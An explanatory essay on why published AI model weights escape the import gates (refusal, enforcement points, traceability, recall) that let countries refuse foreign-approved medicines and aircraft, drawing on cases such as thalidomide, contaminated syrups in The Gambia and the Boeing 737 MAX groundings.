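# Why open-weight AI releases escape the import gates that protect mutual recognition of medicines and aircraft

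## What is mutual recognition, and what does it mean to publish a model's weights?

Mutual recognition is an agreement by which countries accept some of each other's inspections, tests, certificates or approvals in place of their own. An approval is a government's permission to sell, fly or use a product, or to publish an AI model. Governments use mutual recognition for medicines, aircraft, telecoms equipment and many other goods, mainly so that companies need not prove the same thing twice, and several writers have proposed it for AI. A medicine approved by a foreign regulator must still be imported, and the home regulator can usually refuse it entry. But when a developer abroad publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone at home can download them within the hour, even if the home government disagrees with the foreign approval.

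### What one country can accept from another

In its most limited form, mutual recognition means accepting another country's inspections. A regulator that wants to know whether a drug factory is clean can send its own inspectors or read another country's inspection report. Medicines regulators share these reports through a network called the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme. It began with a treaty on recognising inspection certificates, according to the OECD's *Examples of mutual recognition agreements hosted by international organisations* (the OECD is an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries). In the early 1990s the regulators replaced the treaty with voluntary sharing of inspection reports, which does not commit a regulator to accept what it reads.

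Countries can have a stricter duty to accept each other's test results. In 1981, OECD members decided that they must accept safety data on a chemical from a laboratory in any other member country if the laboratory followed the agreed test guidelines and laboratory standards. Repeating tests is expensive: the OECD estimates that testing one new pesticide ingredient costs about €21.5 million. The duty covers only the data, so each government still makes its own assessment and may restrict a chemical that another member allows.

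A certificate is a statement by a qualified body that a product meets a set of rules. In most mutual recognition agreements, those rules are the importing country's. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, counted more than 130 such agreements. The parties recognise each other's competence, accepting that a laboratory in country A knows country B's requirements well enough to certify goods against them before they ship. Country B gives up none of its safety objectives. Even these limited agreements have been hard to put into practice. The US and the EU signed one covering six sectors in 1998. When Correia de Brito and colleagues studied it, two of the six were working, and they covered about a fifth of the trade that the negotiators had expected.

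Accepting a foreign regulator's final approval is a much bigger step, because that regulator's view of how safe is safe enough replaces one's own. For goods in general, Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two systems in which countries recognise each other's rules in this way, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Both rest on unusually deep economic integration. The EU has a permanent body, the European Commission, to monitor compliance and a court that can overrule governments, yet it still leaves member states some exceptions.

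Regulators have another term, reliance, for using a foreign authority's work as evidence while still making their own decision. Under the World Health Organization's definition, which medicines regulators repeat in ICMRA's *Statement from Global Medicines Regulators on the Value of Regulatory Reliance*, the relying authority gives "significant weight" to the foreign assessment but remains "independent, responsible and accountable" for its decision. IMDRF's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), a guide by an international forum of device regulators, describes an example from Singapore. The Health Sciences Authority there offers a shortened review for devices that a listed foreign regulator has already approved, but it can ask the manufacturer for more information and makes the final decision itself.

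People use "recognition" for nearly all of this. IMDRF defines it as accepting another regulator's decision. WHO's safety manual *Covid-19 vaccines* describes mutual recognition as "full reliance", the highest level on a scale of reliance. Trade officials also use the term for accepting a laboratory's certificate.

The strong sense is also weaker in practice than it sounds. Australia is one of IMDRF's examples of recognition, but its regulator treats a foreign approval as support for an application to Australia's own register, may audit that application, and holds the device to Australian requirements regardless of the overseas evidence. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, describes a similar approach in its *Statement of policy intent*. It recognises foreign approvals of medicines and plans to do so for devices, but intends to retain its own authority. So a call for "mutual recognition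 of AI approvals" could mean anything from reading another government's test report to leaving the decision entirely to that government.

### What an import gate consists of

An import gate is the legal and practical power of a country to keep a product out, or to stop its use there, after another country has approved it. A working gate has four parts:

1. The law lets the government refuse the product, or withdraw permission later.
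2. There is a physical or commercial point where officials can enforce the refusal, such as a port, a wholesaler or a pharmacy.
3. The product is traceable, so that officials can tell the approved article from a different one and find out who has it.
4. Someone can recall the product, meaning take it back or out of use after its release.

A regulator can revoke the licence for a tablet and recover most of a batch by notifying pharmacies, because each box carries a batch number and the wholesaler keeps boxes in a warehouse. Without the warehouse and the batch number, the regulator could still revoke the licence, but doing so would achieve little more than announcing its disapproval.

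Recognition schemes mostly leave these controls in place. Medicine agreements typically cover factory inspections and leave licensing to each country, while aviation authorities usually validate a foreign certificate before they issue their own. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) counts safety monitoring, market surveillance and oversight of local distribution among the tasks that no foreign authority can do on a country's behalf. This is a large part of why governments can tolerate recognition, because a government that later regrets accepting a foreign approval still knows who the importer is.

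Traceability also matters when a regulator accepts a foreign approval, because the regulator is relying on the product being the one that was approved. According to IMDRF, Brazil's health regulator gives its shortened review only to a device that is essentially identical to the one the foreign authority approved, and the foreign approval document has to name the device, its manufacturer, its intended use and its instructions.

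### Weights, open weights and hosted access

The model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to what a user types. Training is an expensive process that adjusts the weights little by little until the model's outputs fit the training data. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them so that anyone can download, run and modify them.

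Publishing a model's weights is less than open source in the traditional sense. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many developers publish the weights but hold back the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. For most purposes they don't need to, because they can run the weights on their own machines. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning costs little and can remove the developer's safeguards. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which users weakened the safeguards by accident and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change.

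An official applying Brazil's test of identity would have trouble early on, because altered versions of a model circulate alongside the original. Hugging Face, the site where developers usually publish weights, held more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025. A licence can forbid particular uses, but Özcan and colleagues think developers have limited means of enforcing one. They mention alleged Chinese military use of Meta's open models, which Meta's licence prohibited.

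Hosted access is the other common way to offer a model. The weights stay on the provider's servers, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. The provider can log or refuse requests, block a country or shut the service down.

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred non-US nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access to them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. Even if the policy was erratic, it did cut off access. But the US government made that decision, and cyber defenders in partner countries lost access because of it. An importing country can order a provider to stop serving its residents, which is a kind of import gate, but this depends on a company that still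 controls access to the model.

A developer loses control of a model once other people have its weights. It then holds one copy among many, and there is, as Özcan and colleagues put it, "no undo button". A foreign government can still forbid its own firms to use the model, but it has no shipment to stop and nobody it can order to recall the copies. Recognition ordinarily means deciding to admit a product that a country could have kept out. When weights are published, the product is already in the country before any official has considered whether to recognise it.

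### Who has proposed mutual recognition for AI?

*Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (Kulothungan and Gupta, 2025), a comparison of AI policy in the US, the EU and Asia, makes the proposal that would hand over the most authority. Governments would agree on common criteria for safety and risk assessment. A model approved under one framework, such as the EU's AI Act, would then be recognised in other markets if it met shared baseline requirements. Governments would also recognise each other's data-protection regimes so that data could cross borders.

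The proposal uses "certified" and "approved" interchangeably, but in existing trade agreements a certificate usually shows that a product meets the importer's own rules, while an approval under the AI Act would show that it meets Europe's. This makes it hard to say how much an American regulator would be giving up.

Kulothungan and Gupta do not mention open weights, and their other proposals suggest that they had a different kind of product in mind. Their worked example is the self-driving car, which a country can stop at the border or take off the road. They also propose a licence that depends on performance after release. The regulator would count incidents per 10 million user interactions and suspend or modify the licence of a system that fell short. A company that hosts a model could supply that count and carry out the suspension. When a model runs on thousands of private computers, no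 one knows the number of interactions, and suspending the licence does not remove the copies.

Other proposals require less of governments. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes certification as the common layer between different national rules, and would extend two existing networks, the International Accreditation Forum and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, to AI. According to StandardsPortal, members of such networks voluntarily agree to recognise each other's testing, certification, inspection or accreditation. Correia de Brito and colleagues note that such arrangements create no obligations for governments. *Looking ahead* (2025), from Oxford, suggests that the EU's AI Office and the UK's AI institute align their methods so that each could recognise the other's measurements of risk.

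The companies have suggested similar ideas. OpenAI backs a standards effort called Appia and says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it hopes common assessment criteria will let national institutions trust each other's work. According to Plushcap's summary, an Anthropic post on third-party testing mentions shared standards and mutual recognition agreements. These are all proposals about evidence, which is just as useful to a foreign government whether or not a model's weights are public.

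It is also unclear whether governments have any approvals to recognise. The British, Japanese and Canadian governments test models themselves, with the developers' agreement, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The British and Japanese evaluators cannot compel a developer to change a model. Another government could accept their test results, but these evaluators grant no permission that it could recognise.

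The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes further on paper. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) summarizes it as requiring a developer that signs the code and finds a risk unacceptable to withhold, withdraw, recall or restrict the model. The developer makes the initial finding, and a recall is possible only if the product can be taken back.

American developers disagree about whether there should be an approval at all. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* contrasts two plans that appeared eight days apart in 2026. Under OpenAI's plan, the evaluator could not block a deployment. Anthropic's plan, modelled on the US aviation regulator, would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests. Only Anthropic's plan would produce a full approval, and the power to reverse a deployment would have much more effect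 on a hosted model than on published weights.

The Beijing-based World Internet Conference graded 24 countries on 22 indicators in its *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Fewer than 30% of the countries have "relatively stable arrangements" on the indicator that includes mutual recognition of certification. That indicator also covers dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement, so it doesn't measure mutual recognition alone.

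The figure is a poor measure of recognition. Only the top grade requires a country's accreditation body to belong to one of the two international accreditation networks, and the criterion does not mention AI. A country can earn the next grade down, which also counts as "relatively stable", through joint investigations, rulings against foreign providers and a channel for disputes or market access, without any recognition arrangement. A country that has joined an accreditation network but done nothing else on the list gets the lowest grade.

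The World Internet Conference covers open weights under a separate indicator, which records whether a country has any rules, guidance or restrictions for open models. Its recommendations also mostly treat open models separately from mutual recognition. It recommends that countries start with joint tests and "gradually explore mutual recognition of results" of evaluations. For open models, it suggests phased releases based on their capabilities and potential for misuse, along with records of downstream use. It comes closest to connecting the two subjects under the heading of agents and open models, where it suggests exploring links between cross-border auditing and certification results. It does not discuss whether one country should accept another's permission to publish.

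## How can a country refuse a medicine that another country has approved?

A country can usually refuse a medicine approved elsewhere by not approving it. The company has to apply for a separate approval there, and nobody may sell the medicine until the country grants it. Recognition agreements reduce the work needed to reach that decision, but each country still makes its own. The main exception is the EU, where a country that objects to another member's approval has to persuade the other members or accept it.

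### What the EU and the US accept from each other

The 1998 agreement between the EU and the US included reliance on each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the two sides never fully implemented that part, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). A rewritten version, the *United States – European Union Amended Sectoral Annex* (hosted by the Office of the US Trade Representative), took effect in November 2017. It deals with whether a factory reliably makes a product of the right identity, strength and purity. A regulator that accepts an inspection report under the annex agrees to rely on the report's factual findings but makes no commitment about the medicine itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could accept a French inspector's finding that a factory is in good order and still reject the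 drug because the clinical trials were unconvincing.

Likewise, a company applying to sell a medicine in the EU can submit FDA inspection documents as proof that its factory complies, according to EMA's *Q&A on impact of EU-USA Mutual Recognition Agreement on marketing authorisation applications* (2025). The rest of the application still goes through European review.

Even this limited trust took time to build. The FDA assessed the medicines agency of every EU country separately, and each agency had to submit four inspection reports, its inspectors' training files and a questionnaire on conflicts of interest. Germany did not pass until June 2019, and Slovakia, the last, passed in July. The annex lets either side refuse to rely on the other's inspections. A regulator can decline a report if the report contains material inconsistencies or if defects have been found in the product. It can suspend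 its recognition of a foreign agency, or notify the other side and send its own inspectors. A safeguard clause preserves the importing country's right to protect health "at the level of protection it deems appropriate".

The EU's most tangible concession is on testing. European importers must employ a qualified person, a named expert legally responsible for releasing each batch, who must normally have imported batches retested on arrival. Since July 2019, the qualified person has not had to do this for human medicines both made and tested in the US. Each batch still needs a certificate that it meets the terms of its marketing authorisation, the legal approval to sell the medicine. As of June 2026, the arrangement still excluded human vaccines and products made from human plasma.

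### When one EU country objects to another's approval

The EU comes closest to recognising approvals themselves. Under the European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), a company with an approval in one member state can ask others to recognise it. (Some medicines, including most new biotechnology and cancer drugs, go through a separate central procedure that ends in one approval for the whole EU.) Suppose Portugal has approved a tablet and the company now wants to sell it in Denmark and Austria. The procedure runs as follows:

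1. The company submits an identical dossier in all three countries and asks Portugal to act as the reference state. Portugal has 90 days to write an assessment report or update its old one.
2. Denmark and Austria have 90 days to approve the report, the labelling and the patient leaflet. If they do, each issues its own national approval within another 30 days.
3. If Denmark cannot agree, it must explain in detail why the tablet poses a "potential serious risk to public health". A coordination group of national regulators then has 60 days to find a solution.
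4. If the group fails, the case goes to the European Medicines Agency for a scientific opinion, and the European Commission makes a decision that binds all the countries involved.

Denmark could therefore end up licensing a tablet that its own experts would have rejected. The European Union's directive lets Austria, and any other country that accepts Portugal's report, approve the tablet before the dispute is settled, subject to the outcome.

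Whether a country can refuse a medicine depends largely on what counts as a serious risk. The European Commission's *Guideline on the definition of a potential serious risk to public health* (2006) defines it as a significant probability that a serious hazard from the medicine, in its proposed use, will affect public health. Serious hazards include death, hospitalisation, lasting disability and birth defects, and regulators must weigh them against the medicine's benefits. Denmark cannot object merely because its national scientific requirements differ, or because it thinks Portugal's assessment could have been better.

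The ground for objection is wider than its name suggests. The guideline also counts a medicine as a potential serious risk if the data do not soundly support its claimed effect, or if a generic's maker has not adequately shown that the drug behaves in the body like the original. A regulator with real scientific doubts can usually fit them under one of these headings, but it then has to convince others.

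Governments accept this because they have already agreed on common standards for quality, safety and efficacy, and they take part in the committees that settle disputes. They also keep some emergency powers. If a danger emerges after approval, a country can suspend the medicine on its own territory while the EU reviews it.

The EU has just replaced this law. The new directive enters into force on 23 December 2026, and most of the package applies from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), an article by a European network for research on children's medicines. The agreed text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated earlier in the year keeps the basic sequence but makes objecting a little harder. Countries have 60 days instead of 90 to consider the reference state's report. If the coordination group cannot reach consensus, its majority position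 goes to the Commission, which can decide without first asking the agency's scientific committee. An outvoted country can still raise important new scientific questions, and the Commission may then send the case back.

### Recognition that leaves the last word at home

The UK left this system when it left the EU, and its own "recognition" scheme does not oblige it to accept another country's approval. Under the MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* (2025), a company can apply for British approval based on an approval from Australia, Canada, Switzerland, Singapore, Japan, the US or the European Economic Area. The simplest applications take 60 days. Harder cases, such as the first drug in a new class or one whose main trial had no comparison group, follow a 110-day route. If major objections remain at the end of that route, the application reverts to the ordinary 210-day national timetable.

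The MHRA can still reject a medicine if it finds that the evidence isn't robust enough. It doesn't have to show a serious risk to public health to do so, and no committee of foreign regulators can overrule it. The company must disclose whether any other listed regulator has refused the product.

Two of the scheme's conditions limit how far one country's mistake can spread. The foreign regulator must have done its own full review, so a company cannot use an approval that relied on another regulator's. The approval must also be reasonably recent. The longer route originally accepted approvals up to ten years old, but the MHRA cut the limit to five in July 2026, according to the Cell and Gene Therapy Catapult, a British research centre.

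The World Health Organization's guidance on reliance also leaves the final decision to each country. This matters most for countries with small agencies, which could not review every medicine from scratch. They have the same right to refuse a medicine as Britain does, but they may be much less able to notice when they should.

### What happens at the American border

Suppose a German company ships a drug to New Jersey that Germany has approved and the US has not. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bars anyone from introducing a new drug into interstate commerce without the FDA's approval, and the German approval has no legal force in the US. The company still has to apply to the FDA, which may accept the German trials as evidence, even as the main evidence, if it considers them sound and relevant to American patients.

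The FDA can refuse a drug shipment at the port if the drug appears to be unapproved, contaminated or mislabelled. It does not have to prove that the drug would hurt anyone. The importer ordinarily has 90 days to export or destroy the refused goods. The FDA issues import alerts for repeat problems, which let its staff detain a company's shipments without examining each one.

Control continues after a drug enters the country. Wholesalers and pharmacies need licences, and a 2013 law on supply-chain security requires a unique serial number on most packages of prescription drugs. If a drug turns out to be dangerous, the manufacturer usually recalls it. The FDA has no general power to order recalls of ordinary drugs, but it can publicise the danger, seize stock and go to court, so companies rarely resist a recall.

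Some unapproved medicine still gets in because travellers carry it home and patients order it by post. The FDA often tolerates a supply of up to about three months for personal use, for instance when someone has a serious illness and no effective treatment is available in the US. Regulators also deliberately allow unapproved drugs to be used in clinical trials, because companies have to test a drug before it can be approved. In the best-known case of an American refusal, most of the known harm in the US came through that exception.

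### Thalidomide on both sides of the gate

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957. West Germany had no national law requiring manufacturers to prove a medicine safe before selling it, and people could buy thalidomide without a prescription. Pregnant women took it for sleeplessness and morning sickness. A few doses early in pregnancy could stop a child's arms and legs from forming properly, and many of the affected babies died. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in late November 1961, after the paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked it to the malformations. By a common estimate, it affected about 5,000 children in West Germany.

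The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the US in September 1960. Under the law at the time, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the clock. Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962. By the FDA's count, 17 children in the US were born with malformations caused by thalidomide.

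West Germany had about 56 million people at the time and the US about 183 million, so these figures come to roughly 90 affected children per million inhabitants in West Germany and 0.1 per million in the US. Some American survivors believe the official US count missed many cases. Even if it missed nine out of ten, the West German rate would still be about a hundred times higher.

Thalidomide still reached many American patients without FDA approval. While its application was pending, Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors as samples for clinical trials. The doctors gave them to nearly 20,000 patients, including several hundred pregnant women. This was legal because a company did not need the FDA's permission to start a trial, and doctors did not have to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Of the 17 known American cases of birth defects from thalidomide,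 ten involved Merrell's tablets and seven involved tablets from abroad. When FDA inspectors looked for the leftover samples in 1962, they found that some doctors had kept no record of who had received them.

Kelsey's most specific worry was a report of nerve damage in adults who took the drug for a long time. She suspected that it might affect a fetus too, but had no evidence of malformations when she first returned the application. Her refusal allowed time for that evidence to arrive from countries where women were already taking the drug. In October 1962, Congress required the FDA's positive approval before a drug could be sold and gave the agency much more control over trials.

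The harm from thalidomide was concentrated in countries that let it in, whether or not they had deliberately decided to. Grünenthal and its partners sold the drug in more than 40 countries. The usual worldwide estimate is about 10,000 affected children, and something like half of the harm fell outside West Germany. Britain, where thousands of women took the drug, had no licensing system for medicines either.

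### The syrups that India exported to The Gambia

In the summer of 2022, doctors in The Gambia began seeing unusually many young children with kidney failure. In October the World Health Organization linked the deaths of 66 children to four syrups made by Maiden Pharmaceuticals in the Indian state of Haryana. Laboratory tests had found that the syrups contained diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, toxic industrial chemicals that sometimes contaminate the solvents used in syrups. Maiden denied wrongdoing, and Indian officials reported that their tests of retained samples found no contamination. But Gambian and American investigators concluded that the evidence strongly suggested contaminated imported medicines had caused the illnesses.

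The Indian health ministry said that Maiden was licensed to make these syrups only for export, and that importing countries usually test such products themselves. The Gambia had no laboratory that could do so and had to send samples abroad after children had already died. Its government had the legal power to refuse the syrups, but nobody in the country could find out that it should. The recall relied on volunteers going from house to house to collect bottles.

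Nobody could legally buy these syrups in India, so India's lax oversight led to deaths in Gambia before it did at home. Three years later, in 2025, another contaminated syrup, Coldrif, killed at least 20 children in India.

In 2023, India began requiring a government-approved laboratory to test cough syrups before export, and The Gambia began requiring Indian medicines to be inspected and tested before shipment. The Gambian rule in effect moved the import gate to India, because the testing could be done there. This was possible because the medicines were physical goods that could be checked before they left India.

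### When the resistance travels without the drug

Antibiotic resistance is a harder case, because a country can keep a drug out entirely and still be harmed by its use elsewhere. When people or farm animals take an antibiotic, the bacteria that survive it multiply, and some can pass their resistance genes to other bacteria. Resistant bacteria can then enter the country in people, animals and food, and import checks for the drug won't detect them.

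Australia has never approved fluoroquinolones, an important group of antibiotics for humans, for use in animals raised for food. But *Emergence of Fluoroquinolone-Resistant Campylobacter jejuni and Campylobacter coli among Australian Chickens in the Absence of Fluoroquinolone Use* (Abraham et al., 2020) reports that about 15% of samples of *Campylobacter jejuni*, a common cause of food poisoning, taken from chickens at slaughter were resistant to these drugs. The resistant samples belonged to only a few strains, which is consistent with their having come from outside the farms, perhaps carried by people or wild birds, and then spread.

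Travellers can bring resistant bacteria home without falling ill. Arcilla and colleagues (2017), in *Import and spread of extended-spectrum β-lactamase-producing Enterobacteriaceae by international travellers*, tested Dutch travellers before and after their trips for gut bacteria that can break down many penicillins and related antibiotics. Of the 1,847 who carried none before leaving, 34% had them on return. The figure was about 75% among those who had been to southern Asia. Some travellers later passed the bacteria on to people in their households.

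Countries have mostly approved the same antibiotics for people, so lenient approvals explain only part of the difference in resistance between them. Much of it comes from how freely pharmacies sell antibiotics, how farmers use them and how well sanitation works. Some resistance also develops within every country. Australia's refusal had some benefit, since most of the *Campylobacter* in its chickens remained susceptible to every antibiotic tested. But its regulator could only decide what Australian farmers gave their animals. Reducing the resistance that arrives from abroad would require other countries to change how they use antibiotics, which Australia can ask for but cannot impose at its border.

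## How can a country refuse an aircraft that another country has certified?

A country can refuse to register a foreign-designed aircraft, much as it can refuse to license a foreign medicine. It has less power over visiting aircraft registered abroad, because a 1944 treaty normally requires it to accept the safety certificate issued by the country of registration. But if a type of aircraft turns out to be dangerous, a government can close its airspace to it within hours, as dozens did to the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019.

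### Who approves an aircraft?

Suppose Ethiopian Airlines flies a Boeing 737 from Addis Ababa to Nairobi. The US is the state of design because Boeing is an American company. Its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), examines the design and issues a type certificate, which approves the model rather than any particular plane. The FAA also has to warn other countries if it later finds a defect that needs fixing.

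Ethiopia is the state of registry. Every aircraft that flies internationally has the nationality of the country that registers it, and that country issues a certificate of airworthiness for that particular plane. Ethiopian officials must be satisfied that the design is acceptable, that the plane matches it and that the airline maintains the plane properly. They could re-examine the design themselves, but few countries have enough engineers to do that for an airliner, so most rely heavily on the type certificate from the state of design.

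Kenya is only the destination, so its officials can check the plane's papers when it lands, but they don't need to have examined the design or the plane itself.

### The duty to accept a visiting aircraft

International flying would hardly work if every country on a route insisted on examining every plane. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), therefore makes acceptance the normal rule. Article 33 obliges states to recognise a certificate of airworthiness from the country where an aircraft is registered if the requirements behind it are "equal to or above the minimum standards" that ICAO sets (FCDO, 1953).

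A country has less power to refuse a foreign aircraft than a foreign medicine, which it can keep out by withholding its own approval. Kenya, for example, must accept an Ethiopian plane's certificate unless it has grounds to think that Ethiopia's requirements fall below the international minimum. It cannot turn the plane away just because Kenyan engineers would have demanded another test.

The duty covers only the certificate for an individual aircraft, so Kenya doesn't have to accept the American type certificate if a Kenyan airline wants to register its own Boeing. An aircraft that fell short of an international standard when it was certified must carry a list of its shortfalls and needs permission from each country it enters. The convention also lets a government close its airspace temporarily for public safety, as long as it treats all foreign aircraft alike.

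Some governments check whether other countries meet the minimum standards. The EU banned every Indonesian airline in 2007 over poor safety oversight and did not clear the last of them until June 2018. The FAA rates foreign aviation authorities and stops a country's airlines from adding American routes if its authority fails. These checks assess how well a country supervises its airlines, so they would not normally reveal a fault in a design that the US had certified.

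### How the US and the EU validate each other's designs

When an American manufacturer wants to sell a new airliner to European airlines, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has to approve the design too. It does this through validation, which means issuing its own certificate based on the FAA's. How much EASA checks depends on the design. The FAA does the same for Airbus.

Since 2011, an agreement between the US and the EU has governed how each accepts or refuses aircraft certified by the other. The FAA and EASA set out the details in *Technical Implementation Procedures For Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*. The current version is Revision 7, from 2023, with an amendment that took effect on 10 June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* page.

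EASA accepts some American approvals without reviewing them. If Boeing makes a major change to an aircraft that the procedures class as "Basic", it does not have to apply to EASA. The FAA checks the change against both American and European requirements, and EASA then counts it as approved, although it can ask for the data. According to EASA's summary of the previous revision of the procedures, the agencies also accept each other's approvals of repair designs and of equipment built to a common standard.

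Other approvals require an application but little engineering work. For instance, a used light aircraft exported from the US may have a modification that the FAA has approved but EASA has not. If the company behind the modification won't apply to EASA, EASA can approve the modification for that one aircraft after checking the documents and looking for known safety problems.

EASA keeps its technical review for designs with more novelty or risk. According to EASA's *EU/US BASA Safety Emphasis Items (SEI) List for CS-23*, new type certificates get this review, except for most piston engines and propellers. So does a change to an existing design if any of the following applies:

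- The FAA has granted a new exemption from a rule, written a special condition for a feature that the rules don't cover, or accepted another way of reaching the same level of safety.
- The FAA has classed the change as "significant".
- The change affects a safety order that EASA issued on its own.

Even then, EASA's engineers work from a list of topics where the two sides' rules differ or where problems have come up before, rather than repeating the FAA's whole examination. EASA's (2025) list for large American aeroplanes now includes multicore processors and the risk of running off a runway. The FAA has a similar list for European ones.

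Both agencies had reasonably wanted to do less of this checking, because manufacturers were paying for the same tests twice. In 2016 they published a plan to concentrate on the riskier designs, and the next year they revised their procedures to allow more acceptance "without technical involvement" (Aviation Today, 2017).

Countries that only buy aircraft have no comparable arrangement. *FAA, EASA Publish TIP 7 & Update AIR Contacts*, from the repair-shop trade association ARSA, quotes the FAA as saying it makes such agreements only with countries that manufacture aircraft. A small country can still refuse to register a plane, but it probably won't have engineers who have spent years arguing with the FAA about the design.

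### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is an updated version of an airliner that first flew in 1967. Its engines are larger and sit further forward, which tended to pitch the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software could force the nose down repeatedly during normal flight.

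The FAA certified the first version, the MAX 8, on 8 March 2017, and EASA validated it later that month. Boeing had persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA staff about the software. Foreign regulators were therefore relying on an authority that had been misled. Reviewers save a lot of work by concentrating on the new and unusual parts of a design, but they need to know which parts those are.

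On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual. In December, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. Regulators around the world left the plane in service. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

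China grounded its Boeing 737 MAXs on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. On 12 March, EASA issued two orders, one grounding European airlines' MAXs and the other barring foreign airlines from flying the MAX into, within or out of the EU. The FAA at first said it had no basis for a grounding, but it ordered one on 13 March after seeing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site. By then, most other countries had acted.

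The groundings worked because airliners are easy to find. About 390 MAXs were in service, each with a registration mark and a known operator, and none could carry passengers without an airport and air traffic control. Regulators could stop the whole fleet by contacting a few dozen airlines, but they have no list of who holds copies of a published AI model.

National regulators also decided separately when the plane could fly again:

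| Country | Grounded | Allowed to return | Conditions and later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | MCAS has to compare two sensors; changes to wiring; new pilot training |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | 20 January 2021 | Pilots may switch off a false stall warning |
| EU | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | Pilots may switch off a false stall warning; temporary ban on using the autopilot for certain precise approaches |
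| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 | Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights in January 2023 |
| Indonesia | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 | Lion Air's home country |
| Ethiopia | 10 March 2019, by the airline itself | February 2022 | Ethiopian Airlines returned the plane to service |

EASA insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself and on examining parts of the flight controls beyond MCAS. It cleared the plane about ten weeks after the US did. China cleared it more than a year after the US, and Chinese airlines waited another year before flying it again. The two countries were in a trade dispute throughout, so it is hard to tell how much of the Chinese delay was about safety.

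These gates prevented further deaths, but only after two crashes. After the first crash, every government had the legal power to ground the MAX, but none did for 19 weeks. The Indonesian and Ethiopian authorities could also have declined to register the plane in the first place, but to have a reason, they would have had to find a fault that the FAA and EASA had both missed. The Gambia was in a similar position with the contaminated syrups.

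Only eight of the 346 victims were American. Nearly everyone on the Lion Air flight was Indonesian. Kenyans were the largest national group on the Ethiopian flight, with 32 victims, and their government had not been responsible for approving the plane. This is strong evidence that a mistaken approval can do the most harm abroad even when importing countries have gates.

Two crashes are too few to show that importing countries usually fare worse. American airlines operated fewer than a fifth of the MAXs in service, so both crashes could easily have involved foreign airlines by chance. Indonesian investigators also blamed a miscalibrated sensor and poor maintenance records, so the American approval was not the only cause. But the FAA had certified a design in which one bad sensor could bring down the plane, and that flaw reached every country where airlines flew the MAX.

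Regulators have since become less trusting. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, told The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026) that Canada had "essentially rubber-stamped" the MAX and now examines foreign designs closely. The FAA now delegates fewer tasks to manufacturers and looks harder at their assumptions about how quickly pilots will react, according to its *Certification Reform Efforts*. The FAA (2026) approved the MAX-7, a smaller version of the plane, on 3 August after reviewing the design for almost a decade.

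### The dispute over Gulfstream jets

More independent checking also creates more opportunities for trade disputes. Gulfstream, an American maker of business jets, competes with Bombardier of Montreal. The FAA certified Gulfstream's G500 in 2018, its G600 in 2019, its G700 in 2024 and its G800 in 2025. Canada had approved none of them by the start of 2026. The applications for the two older models had been pending for about six years, according to Business Jet Traveler's *Gulfstream G500/600 and G700/800 Get Transport Canada Nods*. An American owner could still fly a G500 to Toronto, because Article 33 protected visiting aircraft, but a Canadian buyer could not register one in Canada.

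Canada's regulator, Transport Canada, worried about ice forming in the fuel system. According to Gradek, the FAA had allowed Gulfstream to certify its jets first and deal with the icing question later. Associated Press' *Canada approves latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump tariff threat* (2026) reported that the FAA gave the company until the end of 2026 to prove that the fuel systems of the G700 and G800 worked properly in icing conditions. A new exemption like this would call for a technical review under the US–EU procedures, so Canada had an ordinary reason to look more closely. But EASA had approved the G800 at the same time as the FAA.

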